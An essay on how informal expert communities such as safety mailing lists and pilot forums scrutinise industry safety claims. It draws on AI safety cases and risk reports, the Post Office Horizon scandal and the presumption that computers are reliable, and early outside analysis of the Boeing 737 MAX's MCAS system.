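# Informal expert communities as outside critics of industry safety claims

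## Safety documents and the outsiders who read them

An informal expert community is a loose group of people who know a technology professionally and discuss it in public on mailing lists, forums and blogs. Nobody has appointed them, paid them or given them access to review the technology. Much of their debate concerns safety claims, which are a company's statements that its product is acceptably safe or that a given risk from it is low. Makers of aircraft, cars and artificial intelligence (AI) systems make these claims in documents, some of which are published and others only filed with a regulator. Community members read the documents they can obtain, and occasionally one of them says publicly that the company has made a mistake.

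### What a safety claim rests on

A hypothetical company sells an electric kettle and claims that it cannot boil dry, because a switch cuts the power when the water boils. Its evidence is a laboratory test in which engineers boiled 200 kettles 5,000 times each and the switch worked every time. In relying on this test, the company assumes that kettles in people's kitchens behave like those in the laboratory.

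A sceptical reader can challenge the evidence. Perhaps the engineers tested hand-built prototypes, or threw out the runs in which a kettle leaked. The reader can also accept the test but challenge the assumption, because the laboratory used distilled water and hard tap water will coat the switch in limescale within a year. Or the company may have left something out. The switch reacts to steam, and if someone leaves the lid open, the steam escapes into the room without reaching the switch, which no amount of testing with the lid shut would have revealed.

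An outsider usually needs the test records, which the company holds, to dispute the evidence in a safety document. But anyone who knows kettles and kitchens can notice that a kettle's safety document overlooks limescale or an open lid, so outsiders are probably better at challenging assumptions and omissions than data.

In some industries, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, with later users in healthcare, high-rise building and AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, such as the kettle being safe enough, rather than a fact about the process ("we tested the kettle with the best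 available methods") or the product ("the kettle meets the standard"). The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. Our kettle maker could answer the open-lid objection by limiting the claim to use with the lid shut, but the claim would then cover much less.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses a notation in which a developer splits a broad claim into smaller ones. To argue that an AI model poses no cyber risk, for instance, the developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker and argues that each is acceptable. The developer records the assumption that the list is complete as a "side-claim". A "defeater" is a reason why the evidence may fail to support a claim. In the kettle example, all the objections are defeaters, and the open lid defeats the side-claim that the company has thought of every way a kettle can boil dry.

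### Who writes the documents and who sees them

Few of the documents that outsiders argue about are full safety cases. In aviation the main document is the system safety assessment, in which the manufacturer lists how a system can fail, how bad each failure would be and why it is rare enough. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the manufacturer chooses how to show that it complies with the rules and must then obtain a finding of compliance from the agency. The public can read the rules and the circular, but usually not the assessment.

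A published crash statistic is much less substantial. A carmaker, or a road-safety agency using the carmaker's data, announces that cars with some feature crash less often per mile. Nobody outside the publishing body has to approve the figure, and readers usually get the rate without the crash counts and mileages used to calculate it.

When AI developers release a new model, they publish a system card, or model card, describing the model's abilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards. The developer writes and approves the card. Anyone can read it, but outsiders can seldom read the full test material. Critics mostly dispute whether the test results support the developer's conclusions.

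The same developers also publish safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards that a model's abilities require. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its framework voluntary. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The full text is public, and Anthropic (2026) also posts earlier versions on its policy page with the changes marked, so readers can see what the company has added or dropped.

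A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, as eight numbered claims followed by a list of limitations. Claim 7 is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the developer has considered the threats that matter.

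Anthropic gives the public a redacted version of its risk report and at least 200 employees the full one. It calls a report "significantly redacted" if public readers "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". If such a report also covers models above a certain level of ability, the company must bring in an outside reviewer who sees the private text. That reviewer may still be unable to pass the evidence on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

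### How aviation grades failures

The system safety assessment has the most exact rules of these documents. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the binding regulation to standardise the criteria, and the circular explains one acceptable way to comply. The manufacturer gives each possible failure a hazard classification based on how bad its effects would be, and that classification determines how rare the failure must be.

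| Class | Effect | Permitted frequency | Order of magnitude per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
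| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion or less |

Failures with no effect on safety have no limit. For minor failures, the figure is only a reference, and the manufacturer does not have to prove that it is met.

The one-in-a-billion figure is based partly on accident rates from the 1970s. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* reports that airliners then had about four accidents per million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those, or four per 10 million hours. Regulators aimed for fewer than one per 10 million. They assumed, without counting, that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each destroy it. *AMJ 25.1309*, a European advisory text, describes how they divided the allowance equally among these conditions, which gives one in a billion for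 each.

The permitted failure rate falls a hundredfold from major to hazardous, and again from hazardous to catastrophic. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, 3 million hours in all. The limits would allow a major failure 30 times a year across the fleet, a hazardous one about once every three years, and a catastrophic one less than once every 300 years. A manufacturer that classifies a failure one level too low has therefore accepted a far less reliable design, even if every later calculation is correct.

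A failure's severity class often depends on what the manufacturer expects pilots to do. The manufacturer may cite a crew's ability to notice and correct the failure as a reason for a milder class, though the FAA warns against using crew action in place of proper design. The manufacturer has to verify that pilots will recognise the warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. But the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error, so an analysis that runs to nine decimal places can rest on a judgement about how people behave in a noisy cockpit. Working pilots can dispute that judgement without seeing confidential documents, if they know that the manufacturer has made it.

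A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone produces a dangerous outcome. If a flight computer takes its readings from one sensor, and a false reading can bring the aircraft down, that sensor is a single point of failure. The FAA requires the manufacturer to assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. The agency also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent, so adding a second sensor does not help if both share a power supply. It makes a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would rule out, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies.

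As currently worded, this ban covers only catastrophic failures. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the circular in force until August 2024, also advised that a single failure should not significantly reduce the crew's ability to cope. Whether a design may rely on one component can therefore depend on how the manufacturer classified that component's failure, which became central to the dispute over the Boeing 737 MAX.

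### Who counts as an outsider

Regulators can demand documents and keep a product off the market. Auditors and third-party evaluators have access by agreement with the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise and hold no equity in the company. It chose a few evaluators over full publication on the grounds that some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Whistleblowers are insiders who disclose what they have seen at work. Journalists have no special access, but they cultivate people who do and can bring a finding to millions of readers.

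Members of an informal expert community have none of these advantages, but they keep a freedom that evaluators give up. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's published assessment, but it has no such right over an independent blog post. That freedom outweighs the missing advantages when the weakness is publicly visible, but not when the decisive evidence is secret.

People can change roles or hold more than one. An engineer who has criticised a product for years on a mailing list may go to court as a paid expert witness. A former employee can start a blog, and some aviation reporters hold pilot's licences. The role that matters for judging what informal communities can do is the one a person held when they made the finding. A blogger who publishes a leaked memo has passed on a whistleblower's discovery, which is useful but is little evidence of what an outsider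 can find by reading.

Outside readers differ in knowledge as much as in access. In *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the work competently with those who do it. Collins himself was the model for interactional expertise. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes how, after years among gravitational-wave physicists, he could argue with the project's director about the noise in a giant detector. But a reviewer for *American Scientist* pointed out that Collins could neither run the experiments nor work through the mathematics.

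Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. Collins and Evans's main example is the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl reactor contaminated their hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater move on the fells, and they had long experience of grazing sheep beside a nuclear plant. On those points they knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) argue that the scientists went wrong by treating the problem as one of how isotopes behave in soil and vegetation, when it was really about farming sheep on radioactive pasture.

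Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine their knowledge even if only one learns to understand the other. A critic therefore need not write like a company's engineers, as long as someone at the company is able and willing to follow the argument. But Collins and Evans rank scientists who speak outside their specialism with the general public. People at some distance from a technical dispute tend to be more certain about it than those directly involved, because they have heard only a simplified version. A forum of clever people from neighbouring fields is quite prone to this.

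Expertise of either kind can settle only part of a safety decision. Collins and colleagues separate the technical side of a decision, which concerns facts about the world, from the political side, which concerns preferences and priorities. Judging something "acceptably safe" involves both. An engineer may know better than a passenger how often a part will fail, but has no special standing to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

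### Four questions, and the trouble with famous cases

Four questions distinguish useful outside criticism from criticism that only looks good in hindsight: whether the finding was right, whether it came before the harm, whether anyone with power acted, and whether that action can be traced to the critics.

A critic is right only if they identified the actual weakness. Someone who calls a kettle dangerous because its plug will overheat gets no credit if it boils dry instead. An official investigation, later data or an admission by the company can establish whether the critic was right, and a dated post shows when they made the claim. Recalls, groundings and rewritten documents are also fairly easy to find.

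Tracing an action to its cause is much harder. Companies seldom explain why they changed a design, and their lawyers have reasons to prefer that they don't. By the time a manufacturer fits a better switch, its own engineers, a regulator and a newspaper may all have raised the limescale problem, and any one of them could have prompted the change. Critics tend to remember their own letter as the cause. The best evidence is a document in which the decision-maker cites the critic. The next best is a correction that matches an unusual detail that only the critic had raised. A change that follows the criticism by a few weeks is weak evidence, because the company may have planned it already.

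People tend to remember only the warnings that were followed by accidents. Suppose the members of a forum raise 200 alarms in ten years and ten of them are right. Companies quietly fix four of the ten weaknesses, three never cause any harm, and three lead to accidents that people talk about for decades. Judged by those three alone, the forum is always right and nobody ever listens. In fact, it was right one time in twenty, and companies acted on four of its ten correct warnings. The remembered cases overstate the critics' accuracy because they omit the false alarms, and understate their influence because they omit the quiet fixes. A fair estimate would need a record of every alarm, including the silly ones. The nearest thing to such a record is the archive of a mailing list that has kept its old messages.

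## The system safety mailing lists and the Post Office Horizon evidence

Engineers have discussed the safety of computer systems on three long-running mailing lists, and only two of them still have their archives.

The oldest is the RISKS Digest (in full, the Forum on Risks to the Public in Computers and Related Systems). According to *Through the lens of the RISKS Forum*, it began in 1985 as a newsgroup on Usenet, a network of discussion boards older than the web, and the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, sponsored it until 2018. The index in its *Summary of RISKS Volume 1* (1986) dates the first issue to 1 August 1985. That issue covered a collection of computer-related incidents and David Parnas's criticism of the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield.

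Peter G. Neumann, a computer scientist, moderated the digest from the start, gathering contributions into numbered issues. He died on 16 May 2026, five weeks after sending out volume 34, issue 91. *The RISKS Forum Mailing List*, an archive page, carries an August notice that friends and fellow researchers are looking for ways to continue his work. The number of postings had already fallen from 87 in 2020 to 23 in 2025. Because Neumann chose what to publish for four decades, the archive shows well what a well-informed person found worrying at the time, but it doesn't reliably show how often would-be contributors were wrong.

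The safety-critical systems list at the University of York started on 19 May 1995. In *State of Things* (2022), Peter Bernard Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University in Germany, remembered its early discussions as "rich, and rewarding". In the summer of 2012 York moved its email to Google, and many members were shut out by their employers' rules. Ladkin and a colleague opened a replacement, the System Safety list, on 29 August. His founding message, *The Bielefeld List* (2012), mentions about 150 initial members, roughly a fifth of York's total. Some people worried that he was splitting the community. That autumn, according to *The Mailing List(s)*, members voted 188 to 4 against having professional societies host the list.

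York's old messages have been unavailable for well over a decade, as Ladkin told a member in *Mailing list* (2025). Unless members kept their own copies, nobody can count the warnings they raised between 1995 and 2012, or check how many were right. Bielefeld's archive is public, and in *Mailing list archives reminder* (2025) Ladkin promised to remind contributors of that about once a month. It includes long threads about the Boeing 737 MAX. In December 2022, Ladkin proposed closing the list because hardly anyone used it any more, but it survived.

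The Bielefeld list has administrators but does not seem to have an editor who holds messages back. On 17 June 2013, four members posted five messages on one subject in under two and a half hours. Others who joined in over the next three weeks included a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an engineer at a car-parts company, another at a French defence company and a researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

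### Software that is "proven in use"

Their subject was companies' claim that old software is safe to reuse because it has run for years without trouble. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety equipment that relies on electronics, calls such software "proven in use". Ladkin thought the standard's conditions for using the term were too lax. In a white paper, *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (2013), he invented a supplier of temperature sensors to show how such a claim can go wrong. The supplier's software has a good record but fails when the supplier uses it in conditions the record does not cover.

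Ladkin circulated the paper in a thread called *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013). He reported that most people concerned with the standard doubted that companies had enough good data to support such claims, even at the second-lowest of its four safety levels. Matthew Squair (2013) quoted a message from Bertrand Ricque of the defence company Sagem, who knew of no manufacturer with a solid process for collecting data from users. Some manufacturers adjusted their reliability figures by counting the units that customers sent back for repair. But customers usually threw away a broken circuit board unless it was attached to something expensive, so manufacturers had no record of many failures.

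Steve Tockey (2013), a consultant, called the phrase "proven in use" "patently absurd" and wanted weaker wording about the probability of serious defects. Patrick Graydon (2013) doubted that it was even that simple. He read the claim as an argument by analogy: the software worked in one situation, so it will work in a similar one. A count of operating hours cannot show that the two situations are similar, so that needs separate evidence.

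The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2013) proposed that independent auditors check how a company records failures before anyone relies on the records, and again every year. Ladkin (2013) liked the idea but thought that no company would pay for it unless the law forced every company to.

Andy Loebl, the Oak Ridge researcher, described a case in a related thread, *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (2013). An American company and its partner wanted to put their software into new nuclear reactors, arguing that it had already run for four or five decades without a failure. Loebl evaluated this argument for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission between 2008 and 2010. He posted his working notes, which named the MIT professor Nancy Leveson and "the UK, York group" among his main sources, but did not say what the regulator decided. Loebl was working for the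 regulator, so his review was not an outsider's finding, but he did draw on specialists from this field to examine a company's claim.

### How many hours without a failure are enough

Suppose software fails at random, at an average rate of r failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). An engineer who wants 99% confidence that the true rate is below r needs a failure-free run so long that software with rate r would have only a 1% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−rt) equal to 0.01 gives rt = ln 100, or about 4.6, so the run must last about 4.6/r hours.

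The table applies this formula to the failure rates that aviation regulators use. The last column uses the earlier example of a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year, with the same software on every aircraft and no failures.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence | Time the fleet would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 4,600 | About 13 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 460,000 | About 8 weeks |
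| 1 in 10 million hours | 46 million | About 15 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 4.6 billion | About 1,500 years |

A single machine would take about 525,000 years to run for 4.6 billion hours. One copy of the reactor software in Loebl's example, running continuously for 50 years, accumulates about 438,000 hours, which is enough for 99% confidence only in a rate below roughly one failure in 95,000 hours. The company could add up the hours of many copies, but only if they all did the same kind of work.

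Settling for less confidence does not help much, because the engineer still needs about 3/r hours for 95%. In the thread, Ladkin mistakenly wrote that 3/r hours would give 90% confidence. Ben Bradshaw (2013), an engineer at the car-parts company TRW, corrected him, and Ladkin (2013) accepted the correction 25 minutes later.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University London, set out the limits of such testing in a 1993 paper. They later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the immediate trigger was the requirement for some aircraft equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. They had little confidence in DO-178B, the aviation industry's guidance on software. They paraphrased its position as being that nobody could prove such a low failure probability in practice, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some people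 called this paraphrase a caricature.

Their argument also has a Bayesian form, in which the engineer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. According to Ladkin's (2005) summary, testing can leave an engineer confident that software fails less than once in a million hours only if the engineer was about that confident before testing began. Since the best programmers still leave one fault in every few thousand lines of code, Ladkin could not see where that initial confidence would come from.

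An engineer with no initial opinion, who treats every failure rate as equally likely, has even less reason for confidence. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so a year without failures gives only an even chance of another.

Test hours or a service record alone therefore cannot show that software meets the one-in-a-billion standard, although the software may in fact meet it. Testing can still support more modest claims. A reactor's emergency shutdown system, for instance, has to work only when it is needed. If it responds correctly to about 4,600 realistic test demands, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Ladkin told the list that assessors had used such statistics successfully on emergency systems in English nuclear plants.

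List members disagreed about whether the statistics apply to software. Squair argued that a million hours mean no more than one hour, because software does not wear out. A fault is in the code from the beginning and causes a failure only when certain inputs arrive. Ladkin (2013) replied that inputs arrive with some randomness, so failures do too. He added two strict conditions: users must have detected every failure, and the future environment must have exactly the same statistical properties as the past.

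Leveson (2013) thought these conditions hardly ever held. She argued that any change to the software, the hardware, the controlled system or the surroundings invalidates the earlier record unless someone can prove the change is harmless. Her example was the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from the Ariane 4. The software had flown successfully on Ariane 4, but it contributed to the explosion of Ariane 5, which flew a steeper trajectory. She also cited NASA data from real aircraft in which software errors came in bursts, apparently when a flight path came close to a boundary value in the code. If so, the inputs that triggered the errors did not arrive at random.

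In his reply, Ladkin (2013) said that Ariane 5 had broken one of the method's stated conditions and so could not refute the method. He conceded that its assumptions mostly made the method impractical for real software, and that the hard data were usually missing. Peter Bishop (2013), of the consultancy Adelard, added that his own research showed a radically different pattern of use can raise the failure rate massively, though the effect can be small if engineers have deliberately tested the different parts of the code evenly. A company that offers only a large number of hours has not supported its claim on either Ladkin's or Leveson's view.

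One way around the limit may be to start from an assessor's confidence that a program contains no faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to validate a theory based on this approach. Because a program without faults never fails, an assessor who is 99% sure that a program has none can be at least 99% sure that it will never fail, but the hard part is justifying the initial 99%.

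### The claim that Horizon was robust

In 1999, the British Post Office began putting its branch accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters owned most of the branches and ran them as small businesses. If Horizon recorded more money than a branch held, the Post Office treated the difference as a shortfall that the subpostmaster had to explain or repay. It accused many subpostmasters of theft or false accounting. The Justice Gap's *'Swift review' needed of computer evidence in wake of Post Office Horizon* reports that 736 people were prosecuted on Horizon evidence over almost 15 years.

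The Post Office insisted that Horizon was "robust". At the trial of the subpostmaster Seema Misra in October 2010, over a shortfall of about £75,000, the prosecutor told the jury the same and said that Misra would have noticed any computer problem. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, gave evidence for the prosecution. The defence called Charles McLachlan, an expert in computer systems, but he had never worked with Horizon and could only suggest what might have gone wrong. The jury convicted Misra. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, evidence to the later public inquiry showed that the Post Office had known of bugs that a subpostmaster could not have seen, and that it had not disclosed them to the people it prosecuted.

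Even an honest claim that Horizon was robust would have been weak evidence against any one subpostmaster. If 10,000 branches balanced their books once a month, and the software created a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances, there would be one false shortfall a month, or 180 in 15 years. Hardly any subpostmaster would ever see one, and nearly all would call the system reliable. But because the Post Office investigated branches that had shortfalls, its investigators would keep finding the few people who had those false shortfalls.

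### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it easier for the Post Office to rely on Horizon. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it, and Parliament did so in 1999. The courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts this rule in simple terms as "the computer is always right".

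The Post Office had wanted the change. In 1995 it told the Law Commission that prosecutions would be difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate, as Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* reports from the inquiry.

A defendant can rebut the presumption. *The presumption that computers are reliable*, in *Counsel*, explains that the threshold for doing so is low in principle, and that once it is met, the prosecution must prove the system's reliability beyond reasonable doubt. But to raise a specific doubt, a defendant needs the error logs, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held in the Horizon cases. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022), on Bentham's Gaze, quotes the Law Commission's assurance that its regime "would work fairly" and treats the Horizon convictions as proof that it did not.

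A group of subpostmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office, and Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* on 16 December 2019. He found that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. He described the original version of Horizon as "not remotely robust", and wrote that the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable was "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". In April 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled that 39 convictions were unsafe.

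### Who exposed the fault, and when

The subpostmasters were the first to say that Horizon was wrong. They knew their own branches and could see that the figures made no sense, though few could explain why. In this they resembled the sheep farmers in Collins and Evans's example.

The trade magazine Computer Weekly brought isolated complaints together. According to its timeline, subpostmasters formed an action group in September 2009, and two months later a court deferred a theft case because of questions about the computer system. By October 2011, 85 subpostmasters were seeking legal support.

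The Post Office commissioned an outside review in June 2012 from Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants. Its interim report in July 2013 described two software defects that had affected 76 branches, though the firm said it had so far found no system-wide problem. Second Sight had a contract and some access to records, which makes it a third-party evaluator in the terms used here. The Post Office ended the contract in 2015.

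It took a court to get the rest of the records, because no mailing list could order the Post Office to disclose them. In the Bates case, a large share of the legal costs went on forcing the Post Office to disclose documents about Horizon's bugs, according to *Resolving disputes through computer evidence* on Bentham's Gaze. Paid experts could then explain the documents to the judge.

The safety specialists took up the case afterwards. Ladkin (2025) recalls in *Computer Systems and the Law* that he, Littlewood, Thomas and the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby published a study of the legal presumption in 2020. In *The Post Office Horizon IT scandal…*, James Christie (2020) drew on his experience of software testing and fraud investigations to examine the same problem. Ladkin described the case to the Bielefeld list in *Post Office Horizon System* (2020), exactly a year after Fraser's judgment,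 and began with the basic facts, as if many members might not know them.

At least one lawyer had spoken up earlier, though still more than a decade after the first prosecutions. By 2013, the barrister Stephen Mason, who has edited a legal handbook on electronic evidence, was warning a journalist about the presumption, according to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*.

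The specialists were right about the presumption, but they published only after a judge had established that Horizon was unreliable, too late to prevent the convictions. They could have made the general argument much sooner. Littlewood and Strigini's paper appeared four years before the Law Commission's recommendation, and the York list was two years old by then. Members may have objected in 1997, but York's archive is gone, so this is hard to check. One likely reason for the delay is that safety engineers paid more attention to aircraft and reactors than to accounting systems. Ladkin recalls a colleague, Mike Parsons, pointing out in 2024 that computers can hurt people even when nobody regards the system as "safety related".

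People who followed the case also disagree about how much harm the presumption did. Some think it was the main cause of the convictions, while others blame the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew. Ladkin treats these as separate problems. If non-disclosure was the main cause, repealing the presumption in, say, 2005 would have saved fewer people than its critics suppose, because a prosecutor willing to hide an error log could also have told the court that the computer was working properly. But the prosecutor would still have had to offer some evidence, which the defence could then have tested.

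### Reform of the presumption

In 2020 a justice minister, Alex Chalk, asked the barrister Paul Marshall how courts should handle computer evidence. Marshall had already argued for a change in the law in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* (2020). He consulted Ladkin and other specialists, and they sent their recommendations to the ministry in November 2020 and later wrote a shorter briefing note. When members of Parliament asked about new legislation, the government said it had no plans for any.

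By then the specialists were among many calling for reform. The BCS, the chartered institute for IT, had done so in 2021, and former subpostmasters and members of both Houses of Parliament also campaigned for it. In a December 2024 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2024), the peer proposing a change offered the ministry "a group of eminent lawyers and computer scientists" who would gladly do the work. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime supporter of the subpostmasters, pointed out that the minister answering for the government had backed a similar amendment that April, while in opposition.

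In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked the public for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It gave the Horizon scandal as the reason and did not mention the specialists' papers, so there is little basis for crediting the papers with the decision. The ministry's main worry was that if Parliament simply restored section 69, the old rule might now cover text messages, emails and social media posts, which appear in a great many prosecutions. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out photographs, messages and breathalyser readings. The consultation closed on 15 April 2025, and the ministry promised a summary of responses "in due course".

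Baroness Chakrabarti tried to restore section 69 anyway. On 11 February she argued that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some criminal cases, and that a lone defendant cannot look inside a corporation's "black box" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The law reform group JUSTICE briefed Parliament on the amendment in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, hinted at another solution.

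When the Lords returned to the subject on 10 March 2026, they expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts manage cases. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), one peer complained that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron, who had campaigned for repeal, called the approach a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could challenge a computer record without proper access to the system that produced it.

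Lord Beamish told the same debate about Capture, an accounting program that some branches had run from floppy disks before Horizon. Campaigners had pieced together how it worked after the Post Office said it had no information about it. The first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office had decided to oppose the appeal. The person convicted had died, and their elderly husband was waiting for the result.

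## Boeing 737 MAX: what outsiders worked out between the two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. In both cases, false readings from one sensor set off software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots and engineers were discussing this fault in public nine days after the first crash and four months before the second, whereas computing specialists had written about Horizon only after the convictions.

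### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits so low to the ground that Boeing had to mount these engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too high, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift.

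*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a handling problem found in testing. When pilots pulled back on the control column during a manoeuvre called a high-speed wind-up turn, they felt its resistance slacken, although FAA rules required a smooth response. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this.

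MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Airliner pilots tilt the whole stabilizer to "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces hinged to the back of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, the elevators may not be able to counteract it.

A false activation went like this:

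1. A pilot is flying by hand with the wing flaps up. (MCAS does not run when the autopilot is on or the flaps are down.)
2. One of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes gives a reading that is far too high. MCAS uses only one vane at a time, so it has nothing to check the reading against.
3. The flight computer tilts the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second for just under ten seconds, or up to 2.5 degrees in all. The nose drops.
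4. The pilot presses a thumb switch on the column, which stops the movement and brings the nose back up.
5. About five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, the vane still reads too high, and the computer starts again.
6. This continues until the pilots flip the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim, and turn a wheel by hand for the rest of the flight.

On earlier 737s, a pilot could also stop nose-down trim by pulling back on the column, but that did not work against MCAS. Boeing had already put a gentler version of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column.

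### The first notices and the PPRuNe thread

On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the trim system push the nose down repeatedly. It directed pilots to the existing checklist for a "runaway stabilizer", which ends with the cutout switches. The FAA issued an emergency directive to the same effect the next day. Neither document named MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft because, it later explained, an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described the system in a message to airlines on 10 November. Most 737 MAX crews had never heard of it, because in 2016 Boeing had asked the FAA to let it leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed.

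PPRuNe, the Professional Pilots Rumour Network, is a forum where pilots and engineers post mostly under pseudonyms. Its thread on the crash, *Indonesian aircraft missing off Jakarta* (2018), shows how quickly readers found the weak point. A member posted the bulletin on 7 November. Within 40 minutes another asked why it spoke of one faulty sensor when the aircraft had two: "surely the system should flag up the different readings". That evening a third member read the FAA's directive and bluntly concluded that one bad sensor would make the aircraft repeatedly try to kill everyone on board. Someone else found it "inconceivable" that nobody had tested the system with a false reading.

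On the same pages, several members wrongly assumed that the fault lay in the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabilizer during manual flight, and argued about whether it used angle-of-attack data. They had little chance of identifying the right system, because Boeing and the FAA had not named it. One member assured the others that the aircraft "remains perfectly controllable" even with the trim at its mechanical limit, which the flight data soon made hard to believe. Another complained that moderators had deleted his posts on angle of attack and stability, so the surviving thread is not a full record.

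A member of the thread pointed out that trim which stops when the pilot intervenes and starts again a few seconds later is not really a "runaway", so a crew might not recognise it as the emergency that the checklist was for. This objection turned out to matter a great deal, though the same member thought most pilots would reach for the cutout switches after the second or third time.

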